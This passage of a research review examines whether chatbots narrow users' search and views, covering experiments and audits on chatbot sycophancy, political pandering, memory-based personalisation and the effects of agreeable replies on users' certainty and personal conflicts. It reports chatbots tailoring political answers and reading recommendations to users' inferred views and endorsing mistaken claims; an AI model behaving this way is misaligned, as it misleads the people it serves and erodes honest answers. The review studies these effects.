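People can search too narrowly even when they have no belief to protect. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), 362 people from New York and New Jersey chose a live event from about 4,000 listed on Ticketmaster. One group used drop-down menus and a keyword box, another used a RAG chatbot, and a third had both. One participant in 20 won either a ticket to the chosen event or money, so people had a reason to pick something they liked.

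The catalogue had three categories: music, sport, and arts and theatre. Chatbot users searched an average of 1.10 categories, compared with 1.87 for people with menus and 1.62 for people with both a chatbot and menus. Chatbot users also made about twice as many searches as people with menus for things the catalogue didn't contain. One person asked for food events, but a menu would have shown that there were none. Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber, because people ask for what they already have in mind and the system returns it.

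Chatbot users were less satisfied with the events they chose than either of the other groups. The difference was concentrated among the 35% of participants who had nothing particular in mind. Among them, chatbot users valued their chosen event at about $16 less than people who used menus did. People looking for a specific artist or team did just as well with the chatbot.

The chatbot also took up time that people might have spent looking at events. Its users spent 37% of their session typing and waiting for replies, compared with under 3% for people using menus. More chatbot users chose one of the first ten events they saw (63% against 49%). Allu and Kagan can't tell whether they were tired of prompting or had correctly judged that the rest of the list was no better.

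However, the experiment compared a chatbot with a menu, and Google's home page is also an empty box. Someone who types "jazz this weekend" into Google has to think of jazz first, just as they would with a chatbot. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing people what is available than for preferring search engines to chatbots. The results from the group with both tools support this reading, since adding a chatbot to a visible menu did no detectable harm.

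### Model, topic and outcome

| Experiment | Model | Topic | What the chatbot users did | Length of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, Study 1 | GPT-4 | US political disputes | Asked more slanted questions, with no extra change of opinion | About 20 minutes, including surveys |
| Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Long-running debates | Learned about as many new arguments | About 8 minutes |
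| Melumad and Yun | ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview | Practical advice, such as gardening | Wrote shorter advice that was more alike | One session, shorter than with web search |
| Allu and Kagan | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Live events | Searched fewer categories | About 4 minutes |
| Jacob and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | Facts about politicians | Accepted more wrong answers | Up to 2 hours |

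The choice of what to measure explains more of the disagreement between studies than any other factor. Researchers who measured how people use a chatbot, such as how they word questions, how long they read and how many categories they try, mostly found narrowing. Those who asked people for their opinions before and after mostly found no difference between the tools. Sharma and colleagues found both patterns in the same participants. A single session with either tool is unlikely to shift long-held opinions. The exception is the reaction to new articles in Sharma and colleagues' first study, which later researchers did not try to reproduce.

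Newer models don't obviously remove the problem. Allu and Kagan randomly assigned chatbot users to an older model or one of two newer ones and found no significant difference in any main outcome. But a separate, fixed program chose the events and the models only worded the replies, so a better model had little chance to widen anyone's search. A model that responded to "concerts" by mentioning the theatre listings might have done better.

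None of the four other experiments measured which side people's questions favoured, so there is no comparable test of slanted questions with newer models. The evidence for the increase from 1.5% to about 15% still comes only from 40 people who used a search engine and 75 who used a chatbot built on a 2023 model.

### Use over months

Every experiment in the table lasted an afternoon or less and restricted some or all of its participants to a single tool. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) instead studied people's ordinary browsing, using 2019 to 2024 records from a large US panel and detailed data from 226 people who had installed tracking software in their browsers. After people started using chatbots, they visited more different websites each week, and this increase lasted. Their use of search engines also rose, but only briefly.

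This doesn't prove that chatbots broaden anyone's reading. A new job, for example, could lead someone to start using ChatGPT and visiting unfamiliar websites in the same month. Visiting more websites also doesn't necessarily expose people to more points of view.

In the detailed data, people visited about 6 sites in browsing sessions where they used a chatbot but no search engine, 17 when they used only a search engine, 21 when they used both, and about 6 when they used neither. The low number for chatbot-only sessions doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots narrow what people see, because the same people visited about as few sites without a chatbot, and some tasks, such as rewriting an email with ChatGPT, don't require visiting other sites.

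People rarely used a chatbot without also using a search engine in the same session, so an experiment that forbids Google imposes a restriction that few of them face at home. When people switched between the two and didn't go back, 60% of the switches were from the search engine to the chatbot. Many users may therefore see a list of sources before they read a chatbot's answer, an order that none of the five experiments tested.

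## Whether chatbots give users their own opinions back

The slant in a question affects the answer, whatever the user believes. A chatbot can also adapt to the user, because its input includes the rest of the conversation and sometimes notes from earlier ones. Two people who ask the same question, word for word, may therefore get different answers.

*AI Pandering* (March 2026) found that chatbots moved towards each user's political views, while Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis from the same month found that they drew partisans away from the extremes. Both findings can be true of the same answer, though they seem to conflict. A chatbot that gives a committed conservative a mildly conservative reply has moved towards her views, but the reply is still more moderate than she is.

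### Where agreement comes from

Part of chatbots' tendency to give users their own opinions back arises before they are trained as assistants. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that when a language model learns to continue a text, it also learns to mimic the text's author. For example, the most likely continuation of an angry letter about taxes is more anger about taxes.

Training on human ratings can strengthen this tendency. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes the usual method, in which the model writes four to nine answers to each prompt and people rank them from best to worst. A separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. If people rank answers that agree with the user higher, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

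People may prefer agreement less strongly than this account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries.

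Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right, and the gap was often largest when they were right. The collections differed more on mistaken claims about morals or relationships, where Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The choice of raters may therefore matter more than any general human taste for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings, so they can't say how much sycophancy a given gap would produce.

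Developers also use language models to grade answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude write grading criteria for each. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria that either emphasised a value or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The difference was small but still growing when training ended. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

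OpenAI released a much larger change to the public in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. It withdrew the update after users posted examples of ChatGPT calling terrible ideas genius. According to One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, GPT-4o had already been growing more sycophantic before the update, and was clearly more sycophantic than o3, another OpenAI model. Several audits of political agreement, including *AI Pandering*, used GPT-4o, so their results may not hold for newer models.

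### How a user's views reach later answers

At every turn, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, so anything the user has said can affect the next reply. With memory, the software also saves notes about the user and adds them to the model's input in new conversations, where they can affect replies in the same way as something the user has just typed.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found that ChatGPT's memory responded more to discussion than to repetition. They opened new accounts for two invented voters, a Democrat and a Republican. ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers stated the same opinions up to ten times. But after eight messages discussing abortion, it stored a note that the Democratic user strongly supported abortion rights. It then saved "I support DEI programs" the first time they stated it.

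They next asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The answers for the Republican mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democrat mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Entering opinions in custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves, had a similar effect. The study shows that political views can carry over to unrelated topics, but it used too few accounts and questions to show how often they do.

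In a larger study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim, and counted how often the models agreed when they should have corrected or qualified it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between profile and message rather than to the extra text.

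Long conversations weakened the effect of the profile, which added only 3.9 points when about 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions separated it from the message. Even without a profile, a conversation in which a user revealed a personality raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, including when that user was a different person.

The choice of model mattered more than the profile. Without any information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also reports differences between models. Memory profiles increased agreement in some, but context about the user did not increase it in GPT 5.1.

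Some of what looks like personalisation may be a general tendency to agree. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same questions with many different user profiles. In 57.8% of sycophantic cases, at least three quarters of the profiles led to sycophancy on the same question, and only 5.5% of cases were specific to a few profiles. This is hard to reconcile with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a stranger's profile had little effect. Each message in their study was written for one particular persona, which may explain part of the difference.

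### Two audits with opposite headlines

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues at Vanderbilt University had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in three tones of voice. The simulated users argued for their positions without naming their ideology. The researchers told them to persuade the chatbot, and to end the chat with one codeword if they succeeded or another if the chatbot would never be convinced.

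Agreement by this measure therefore means that a language model judged itself to have won an argument, which it could have done after a polite concession. Many of the positions were also easy to accept. A chatbot could, without contradicting itself, endorse both one conservative persona's belief that elections should be secure, transparent and trusted by both parties and a liberal persona's belief that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety.

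In most combinations of politics, tone and topic, the simulated users held their original position in over 85% of conversations, so they were not simply giving in. Bisbee and colleagues concede that their simulated users expressed political views more clearly and consistently than most people do, and describe their estimates as an upper limit.

The chatbots' reading recommendations are better evidence, because they don't depend on who claimed to have won. Grok recommended the economist Thomas Piketty only to the progressive persona. ChatGPT made 66% of its George Orwell recommendations to the far-right persona. Users who followed such recommendations would read different books for reasons unrelated to the books' quality.

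According to the news site Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch also used simulated users to test chatbots on 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans. Half the users had no political background, and half had a persona based on real Americans' beliefs. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged users towards the centre-left, which moved most people slightly to the left but moved those on the far left back towards the centre. Grok nudged users towards the centre-right. He found that hardliners on both sides moved towards the centre on average, even when the chatbot knew their politics.

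James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, criticised the method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch did not observe anyone changing their mind. He calculated each user's final opinion as

final opinion = 0.8 × user's initial opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% weight with a study of persuasion in *Science*. Rosen-Birch objects that this study tested chatbots told to persuade people, and did not find that users generally move a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot tells them. He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That seems unfair, because half the simulated users had political personas that the chatbots could have adapted to.

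Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel raise a different objection in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They argue that the encouraging experiments on conspiracy beliefs and partisan attitudes used chatbots designed to challenge people, and they expect commercial chatbots to do the opposite. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and a company that earns money from users' attention has reason to keep them pleased, which could polarise them even if nobody intended it.

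Their point about design applies to the conspiracy experiments but not to Burn-Murdoch's analysis, which tested ordinary chatbots. Their argument about advertising is a forecast, and they offer no evidence that advertisements have changed ChatGPT's answers so far. An economic model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* suggests that, even without advertising, an AI adviser has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe if it gives weight to the user's perceived welfare as well as to accuracy.

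### Moving towards the user without going all the way

Burn-Murdoch's formula guarantees part of his result. On a scale from 0 to 10, a user at 10 can't become more extreme, and any answer below 10 counts as moderating her, even a flattering 9. The formula can't show whether users' views change, but it does measure what matters for partisans, which is how much less extreme the answer is than their own view.

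Timoneda measured this distance in 7,500 conversations with six chatbots. His scripted users were identical except for their politics, which they revealed through opinions in small talk. Each user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models graded the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

GPT-5.5's answers averaged 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing, 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. The answers therefore shifted towards the views of both groups, but those given to liberals stopped short of the most liberal position, and those given to conservatives were a compromise.

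Suppose the two partisans start at 10 and 0. Burn-Murdoch's formula would move them to about 9.7 and 1.0, leaving them 8.7 points apart. If both had received the default answer of 6.79, they would have ended 8 points apart. On these assumptions, adapting to users reduces the convergence by about a third but doesn't cause polarisation. An undecided person at 5 who received the default answer would move to about 5.4, slightly away from the middle.

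Chatbots can also lean towards a user's views when answering a single question. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models political questionnaires, sometimes adding "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." This addition moved GPT-5's average from about −1.1 to +0.5 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The shift towards the user was large, but the new average was still fairly mild. Some individual answers may have been much stronger, since left and right answers offset each other in an average.

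The models also appeared to adapt more to a Republican than to a progressive Democrat. By default, their answers to 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77% of the time. The Republican introduction cut this to between 14 and 43%, while a matching introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93%. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models had less room to move left. When asked what answer an unidentified questioner wanted, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time. A liberal user may therefore hear her own opinion back even if the chatbot hasn't adapted to her.

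These introductions are an unusually strong hint about the user's views. In most research on political sycophancy, users state their ideology outright, according to *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026). Timoneda's small talk is closer to ordinary use. It also let chatbots avoid the question, and most did.

### Opinions, facts and refusals

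Whether the chatbots adapted depended heavily on the topic. In Timoneda's climate questions, 10 on the scale stood for the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans.

| Chatbot | Abortion: replies taking no position | Abortion: average answers when it took one, by user's politics | Climate: average answer to strong sceptics | Climate: average answer to strong believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
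| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate, few answers | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | 6.78 | 8.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | 9.47 | 10.00 |

On climate change, most chatbots gave sceptics and believers nearly the same answer, but Grok did not. In most of its replies to sceptics, Grok accepted that humans cause warming but played down how serious it is, and in about a quarter it sided with them outright. Gemma took no position in nearly half of its replies to sceptics. All six chatbots condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where nothing was at stake, all six agreed with the user. Timoneda concludes that chatbots show restraint on political topics because of developers'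 choices, not because they are unable to adapt to users.

The abortion results also limit how far GPT-5.5's pattern applies to other chatbots. When DeepSeek and Grok took a position with strongly conservative users, their answers averaged close to 0, which is no more moderate than the user. But most of their replies about abortion took no side, which is still less one-sided than a committed partisan's own view.

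Whether a chatbot refuses to take a side can depend on the user. Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its replies to everyone else. If an auditor scored every refusal as a neutral 5, Claude would appear to treat all users alike.

Bisbee and colleagues found a similar difference between topics when they asked ChatGPT factual questions at the end of each conversation. It said no to practically every persona that asked whether vaccines do more harm than good. When the question was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, it gave an explicit "no" to over 85% of liberal and centrist personas but only 60 to 70% of extreme conservative ones. The rest often got a softer answer, such as that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. This answer differs more in tone than in substance, although a reader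 who already suspects fraud might take some comfort from it.

A chatbot's behaviour can also change from one release to the next. Timoneda had tested Grok 3 with the same abortion script in February 2026. When it took a position, its answers followed the user's views, whether liberal or conservative, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users after the second request for a direct answer. By July, Grok 4.3 still followed conservatives but had stopped following liberals, who got answers between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average barely moved, from 5.10 to 4.72, so reporting only that average would have hidden the change.

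### Whether agreement grows during a conversation

Several chatbots in Timoneda's study had already leaned towards the user's views before the user asked directly about abortion, late in the script. Timoneda graded their replies to four opinions that users expressed earlier in small talk. DeepSeek's fourth reply averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, a difference about three times as large as in its first reply. Mistral's replies showed a similar pattern. When the user then asked directly about abortion, both chatbots declined to take a position about three quarters of the time. Grok, by contrast, argued for restrictions with strongly liberal users.

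Much of the adaptation happens early. Bisbee and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the chatbot's messages were to the user's, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity was already around 0.65 to 0.80, and each further round added only 0.0016. Most of the increase came from conversations with extreme conservatives, whose messages had started out least like the chatbot's. Two people arguing about vaccines also use many of the same words, so similar language doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot agreed with the user.

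A simulated user's politics may be easier to detect than a real user's, so Bisbee and colleagues also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They looked for pairs of terms that signal a political side, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored each speaker's vocabulary from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They excluded conversations where the user had asked for a particular political perspective. In the remaining 7,674, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's. When they compared conversations by the same user, the figure was 0.42. Chatbots evidently pick up real users' political vocabulary, even from short exchanges. But a chatbot can repeat a user's term, such as "illegal immigrant", and still disagree with the user's views on immigration.

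In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured both the participants' and the chatbot's opinions. They assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children with GPS. Some participants read a fixed statement written by a language model, while others debated a chatbot that started with its own position. One version of the chatbot also had personal information about the participant.

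Participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Both moved more when the chatbot had the personal information, and both were most likely to move when participants told a personal story. Some of the chatbot's movement may have been a reasonable response to a good argument rather than sycophancy, and the overall change in position doesn't show how much. Either way, participants met less disagreement as the debate went on.

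## What agreement does to a user's beliefs

An agreeable chatbot could make people's views more extreme or more certain, or it could have little effect because people expect flattery. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to chatbots instructed to agree, stay neutral or push back. People who talk to an agreeable chatbot come away surer of themselves than people who talk to a critical one, but they often differ little from people who talk to a neutral or ordinary one.

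### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with a chatbot instructed to question them, and a third with GPT-4o as it normally behaves. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal health care.

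Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief chat. The ordinary chatbot did not make opinions significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers.

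The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effect of validation from the effect of facts. Some chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or objected. Among people whose chatbot supplied facts, those with an agreeable one ended up with more extreme views than those with a disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no difference. One-sided facts therefore seem to have moved people's opinions, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

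Participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones were highly biased. Similarly, participants in Sharma and colleagues' study had not noticed a bias in their own favour.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found no clear effect of sycophancy on opinions. They had 200 Americans discuss social media moderation, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One version had no special instructions, an "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless given a good reason to change, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Opinions moved away from neutral in 19% of discussions with the objective version and in 26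 to 28% with the other three. But each version had only about 50 users, so the experiment could easily have missed effects as small as those Rathje and colleagues found. People may also hold less firm opinions about plastics than about guns.

### Personal conflicts

The largest effects come from experiments about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a critical chatbot, over eight rounds of live chat. The version that *Science* published in 2026 added a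 third experiment, in which 801 people read similar replies and were told that either a person or an AI had written them.

On a seven-point scale, people who got agreeable replies felt more "in the right" by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 point in the real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.5 points in the real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got agreeable ones. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply affected these judgements.

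These effects are so large partly because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. They had no neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how much of the gap came from approval making people surer and how much from disapproval making them less sure.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that criticism accounted for much of the earlier result. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people use either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot to think through conflicts with someone else. After one conversation, those with the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so the two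 results don't directly contradict each other.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested repeated use. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, so uncritical support could do harm. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and a second program removed approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

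Users of the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. They scored no lower on intellectual humility than the neutral group. They also did not rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, had found that sycophantic chatbots inflated such ratings.

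Users of the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation). They spent about as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to users comparing other people with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by their chatbot, but in the agreeable group the difference was only 0.13 points.

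In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26).

This could narrow people's perspectives indirectly, because friends and relatives are often the ones who tell them they are wrong. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure how many viewpoints people heard. The group without a chatbot also did not take the weekly surveys that asked about satisfaction, so it is unclear whether the agreeable chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

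### Ordinary chatbots and deliberately agreeable ones

Few people instruct their chatbot to flatter them, so the effect of an ordinary chatbot matters more in practice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices on both sides. It lowered the choices of people leaning towards the higher option, such as giving a stranger a lot of money, by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the choices of those leaning towards the lower option by 0.10. With the more sycophantic version, these shifts shrank to 0.01 and 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

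Even the more sycophantic chatbot gave some opposing arguments. On average, 77% of its arguments supported the user's initial leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary chatbot. The balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts. The ordinary chatbot also brought weekly AI users closer together than it did less frequent users. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that experienced users have learned to discount flattery, though frequent users may differ in other ways.

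Agreement looks more harmful in tasks where people have to discover that they are wrong. The psychologist Peter Wason devised one such task in 1960. People try to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers by proposing new sets and learning whether each one follows the rule, but they tend to propose only sets that fit their own guess. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that a popular chatbot's default replies during a rule-discovery task raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. A chatbot that builds on a mistaken guess may give the user no evidence that could disprove it.

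*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested novices' understanding of a technical subject before and after they worked on problems with a chatbot. More of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct when they used the less sycophantic of two chatbots. The harm from a sycophantic chatbot is easy to overlook, because it may simply leave a user's wrong beliefs unchanged.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Result | Experiment |
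|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Critical chatbot | People felt more in the right, by 1.0 point on a seven-point scale | Cheng and colleagues, live chat |
| Agreeable | Neutral chatbot | No significant difference in certainty | Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks |
| Agreeable | Chat about pets | Opinions more extreme by 2.68 percentage points | Rathje and colleagues |
| Ordinary | Chat about pets | No significant increase in extremity | Rathje and colleagues |
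| More sycophantic than usual | No chatbot | No significant change in the gap between people with opposite leanings | Conlon and Schwardmann |
| Ordinary | No chatbot | Gap smaller by 0.22 standard deviations | Conlon and Schwardmann |

### Why people like agreeable chatbots

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and pick one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

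In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Participants often described agreeable chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who mistake agreement for impartial judgment have little reason to seek a second opinion.

Naveed and Fain tested how well four versions of a chatbot stuck to correct answers and what people thought of them. On a test of general knowledge, each version answered 53 to 54% of the questions correctly. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for wrong ones. Afterwards, the objective version was correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet people who discussed policy with the objective version gave it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction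 and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary version got 4.41 and 4.26. People also found the objective version the least respectful of the four.

This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different conversations, and users never saw the accuracy scores. People may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement, since its instructions affected both. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

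Developers who rely on users' ratings therefore have a reason to keep chatbots agreeable. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct this, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model's release. But developers seem to gain little by making chatbots more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Commercial chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most users want. If so, competition would keep them at that level rather than make them more sycophantic.

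Developers might be able to reduce a chatbot's effect on users' beliefs without losing much of their approval. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, how much people enjoyed the chatbot depended on whether it validated them, while how extreme their views were depended on whether it gave them one-sided facts. A chatbot could perhaps stay supportive while presenting facts from both sides.

### What users report about their own certainty

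The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs international surveys about AI, asked people how chatbots and social media affected their important beliefs. CIP's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, based on research with just over 2,000 participants, reports that 44.5% of users said AI made them more certain and 4.8% said it made them less certain. For social media, the figures were 38.5% and 13.9%. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* concludes that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media does.

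The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it recorded people's impressions rather than measuring their beliefs before and after. People also use chatbots and social media for different things. Someone who checks a date with a chatbot and finds she was right has good reason to feel more certain, while someone who argues with strangers on social media will meet more opposition. The difference between AI and social media was larger for doubt (9 points) than for added certainty (6 points).

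Users' confidence can rise even without flattery. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, it rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the average change did not differ significantly between the four versions of the chatbot. Talking a subject through may make people surer of it, but the study had no group that went without a chat. Falls in confidence varied more by version, occurring in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, although the evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline. The small share of discussions in which confidence fell fits CIP's finding that few users say AI makes them doubt their beliefs.

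CIP also found that 77.4% of people want AI systems to offer other viewpoints or corrections when a user is discussing something inaccurate. That is hard to reconcile with Ibrahim and colleagues' test, in which most people picked the agreeable chatbot. People may want to hear other viewpoints in principle but not while they are describing their own problems.

Some users both seek agreement and distrust it. In CIP's data, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about delusional thinking were more likely to use AI to validate beliefs that people around them had dismissed (r = 0.37). They were also more likely to feel patronised by its support (r = 0.39) and suspicious of it (r = 0.37).

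### How far the experiments apply to everyday use

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment, and 73.5% were less sycophantic than the ordinary one. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. These were first replies about economic decisions, so the results may not hold for long conversations about a marriage or a political cause.

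In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat study, by contrast, the agreeable model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, while the critical model was unusual compared with those systems. The results are therefore better evidence of what people would gain from a more critical chatbot than of what they lose by using an ordinary chatbot instead of no chatbot.

Little is known about how long the effects last. Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations took about three minutes, and participants made their decisions immediately afterwards. A small shift could fade by the next day, or build up in someone who keeps returning to the same subject. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment gives some evidence against a build-up, since certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the sessions. But their chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations and people chose from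 16 topics, so the experiment did not test the effect of discussing one belief for months with a chatbot that remembers past conversations.

A person can also become more certain without their view narrowing. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident, but they also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The ordinary chatbot also did not widen the gap between opposite-leaning people in how sure they were that the right answer was on their side. Batista and Griffiths's participants, however, became more confident without getting closer to the answer, which counts as individual narrowing.

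Researchers can't check political opinions or personal quarrels against a correct answer, so they also need to examine what the chatbot told people. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely than critical ones to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

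## Why long conversations without outside evidence can drift

Agreement can make people surer of something without making them more likely to be right. Simple probability explains how this can happen, even with a chatbot that only tells the truth.

### What an agreeing reply is worth

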